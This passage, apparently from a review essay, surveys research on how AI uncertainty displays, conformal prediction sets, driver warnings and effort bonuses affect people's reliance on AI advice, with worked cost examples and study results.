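|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| With description and hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| With description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 68 |

The last column counts right moves that people accepted and wrong moves they didn't, based on the 36% accuracy. Accurate hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board. The model's own hedges brought no benefit over the description alone. They were nearly random, since the model's uncertainty on these moves separated right from wrong no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5).

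The model's own hedges seem to have harmed people's decisions in two ways. When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. The second change is small and could be due to chance, but a clean-looking uncertainty map carries the same risk of false reassurance. A developer should therefore test how well a model's uncertainty identifies its errors before expressing it in words.

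The description of the piece contained no uncertainty estimate, yet it cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points. It gave people a fact they could compare with the instruction. Explanations of why a model is unsure are meant to do something similar. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a method that explains a fact-checking model's uncertainty in ordinary sentences. Sun warns that these explanations, too, can be plausible without being faithful.

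### Choosing from a prediction set

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe a system by Straitouri and colleagues in which the expert has to choose an answer from a prediction set. She then doesn't have to judge when to trust the network. Her accuracy is

coverage × accuracy when the set contains the true answer.

Suppose the sets contain the true answer 90% of the time. An expert who is right 75% of the time without them benefits if she picks the true answer from more than 83% of the sets that contain it (0.75 / 0.9). That seems achievable, because the set removes many wrong options. But an expert who is right 95% of the time alone would do worse with the sets, since her accuracy with them can't exceed 90%.

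*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the restriction with 2,751 people. Those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also choose an answer outside it. But the task was labelling images, where a mistake harms nobody, and a dermatologist should be free to diagnose a melanoma that the set leaves out.

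*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. The length of a conformal set also indicates the network's uncertainty, with longer sets meaning more uncertainty.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reported more mixed results. On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with a single answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. Sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the training data. There were about 1,000 possible labels, so a set could be long and slow to check. A sensible display might therefore show one answer when the network's confidence is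 high and a short set when it is lower. If the set would be very long, the display could refer the case without showing a list.

### What should someone do with a set?

Even a short set can leave a doctor unsure what to do, because it doesn't show which answer is more likely. In the image-labelling study, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only those labels. Hullman and colleagues show that no single way of using a set is best without further assumptions about what the person knows and wants.

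Suppose that half of all slides in a clinic are normal, a third mildly abnormal and a sixth severely abnormal. The set for a new slide has 95% coverage and contains "mild" and "severe". The doctor can repeat the smear later or refer the patient now. Delay costs 10 if the abnormality is severe and nothing otherwise, while an unnecessary referral costs 6. Here are three ways in which she could decide:

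| Use of the set | Cost of repeating | Cost of referring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the usual 2:1 ratio of mild to severe, with 5% for normal | 3.2 | 4.1 | Repeat |
| Treat mild and severe as equally likely | 5 | 3 | Refer |
| Avoid the worst outcome | 10 | 6 | Refer |

The first two rows show average costs and the bottom row shows the highest possible cost, so the same set leads to different decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding the worst outcome is the best strategy for a cautious person who knows only the set. This strategy may suit a dangerous disease, but it would lead to too many referrals in many other situations.

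The usual ratio may also be wrong for this slide, because the network selected the set after analysing the image. The clinic could instead count how often each diagnosis was right when this set appeared in the past. This is practical with three diagnoses, which allow only seven non-empty sets, but not with 1,000 labels. Showing calibrated probabilities next to the options would also help, since the doctor could then weigh how likely each diagnosis is against the consequences of getting it wrong.

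### Uncertainty displays in cars

A driver can see the road, so she may have information that the car's network lacks. But she may be looking elsewhere, so an uncertainty display in a car mainly has to get her attention in time. At 100 km/h, taking control one second earlier gives her about 28 more metres.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, tested an uncertainty display with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowy landscape. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. Compared with the other group, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

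In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a greater safety margin, measured as time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation. Unlike the drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study, they trusted the car more than the group without the symbol did.

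Drivers reacted better in both studies, but their trust fell in one and rose in the other. Average trust is therefore as poor a guide here as it was with the tuberculosis scans.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, displayed the uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. Drivers looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, and they took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and disrupted the visual search task they were doing during the drive. The researchers also tried a strip of light and a vibrating seat, which a driver can notice without looking at an instrument.

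In a simulator, researchers can decide when the automation fails and when the display gives a warning. A real network also fails without any warning appearing. The drivers in the first study looked away more when they had the display, which is safe only if it warns them when the automation fails. A car maker would have to repeat these tests with cases where the network misses a pedestrian and the display gives no warning.

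### Reducing overreliance

One common remedy for overreliance is to make people decide before they see the advice. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles this way. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, still well below the AI's own accuracy, which they knew was about 76%. Those who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it. Deciding first may therefore make people rely too little on the advice, as it may have done with the radiographers. No comparison group saw the advice immediately, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped people use it better.

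A first judgement is still useful because it records what the person thought before the AI influenced her and supplies the data for a combined probability. But it takes time, so a hospital might require it only for cases where a missed error would do serious harm.

Asking people to consider whether an AI system's advice is right may not be enough to improve their decisions. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians 20 written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The right diagnosis was in the list for half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis. They diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

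The physicians correctly judged 87% of the lists that contained the right diagnosis but only 36% of those that didn't. They had no information about how reliable each list was. Those who judged a list correctly were more often right about the diagnosis. This doesn't show that being asked to judge the lists helped, because a physician who knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is in the list.

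Feedback on past accuracy would provide some of that missing information. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. But a doctor's own experience can mislead her. If a network is right on 60% of its low-confidence cases, she has about a 90% chance of seeing between 4 and 8 right answers in her first ten such cases. The hospital can give her a better figure by pooling results from all its doctors, such as "right in 61 of the last 100 cases with this confidence". Biopsies and follow-up visits show whether the network was right, but sometimes only months later.

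People may also follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a formula. A rational person follows the model when

model's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − effort / stakes,

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Take the person who is right on 75% of the cases where the model is right on 60%. If the stakes are worth 10 and deciding for herself costs 1 in effort, she should follow the model only if it is at least 65% likely to be right, so she decides for herself. If she is tired and the effort costs 2, the limit falls to 55% and she follows the model, although she knows that she is more accurate.

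To change this, the researchers paid people for effort. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with the AI's answer and confidence. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer. The other two groups earned less for each right answer but got a bonus when they chose to label a photograph themselves and got it right. One of these groups could earn the bonus on every photograph, and the other could earn it only when the AI's confidence was low.

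| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus at low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photograph labelled personally, but with the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly. But when the bonus was available on every photograph, people often entered the AI's answer themselves just to collect the money. The bonus offered only at low confidence did better, especially on photographs where people usually beat the AI.

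The gains in accuracy are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, although the difference between groups of 60 people is only 0.09 standard deviations. Chance could normally explain a difference that small easily, so the result probably depends on how the researchers weighted the data. People with this bonus also finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number finished gives about 15 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus. A clinic with a long queue might not accept fewer right answers in exchange for slightly higher accuracy.

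A rule can also choose between the AI's answer and the person's. After their visual puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well above the next highest, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people made every decision. Because the rule was applied after the experiment, it needs a test on new people and puzzles. Such a rule also depends on how well the AI's confidence separates correct answers from errors, which it did poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiment.
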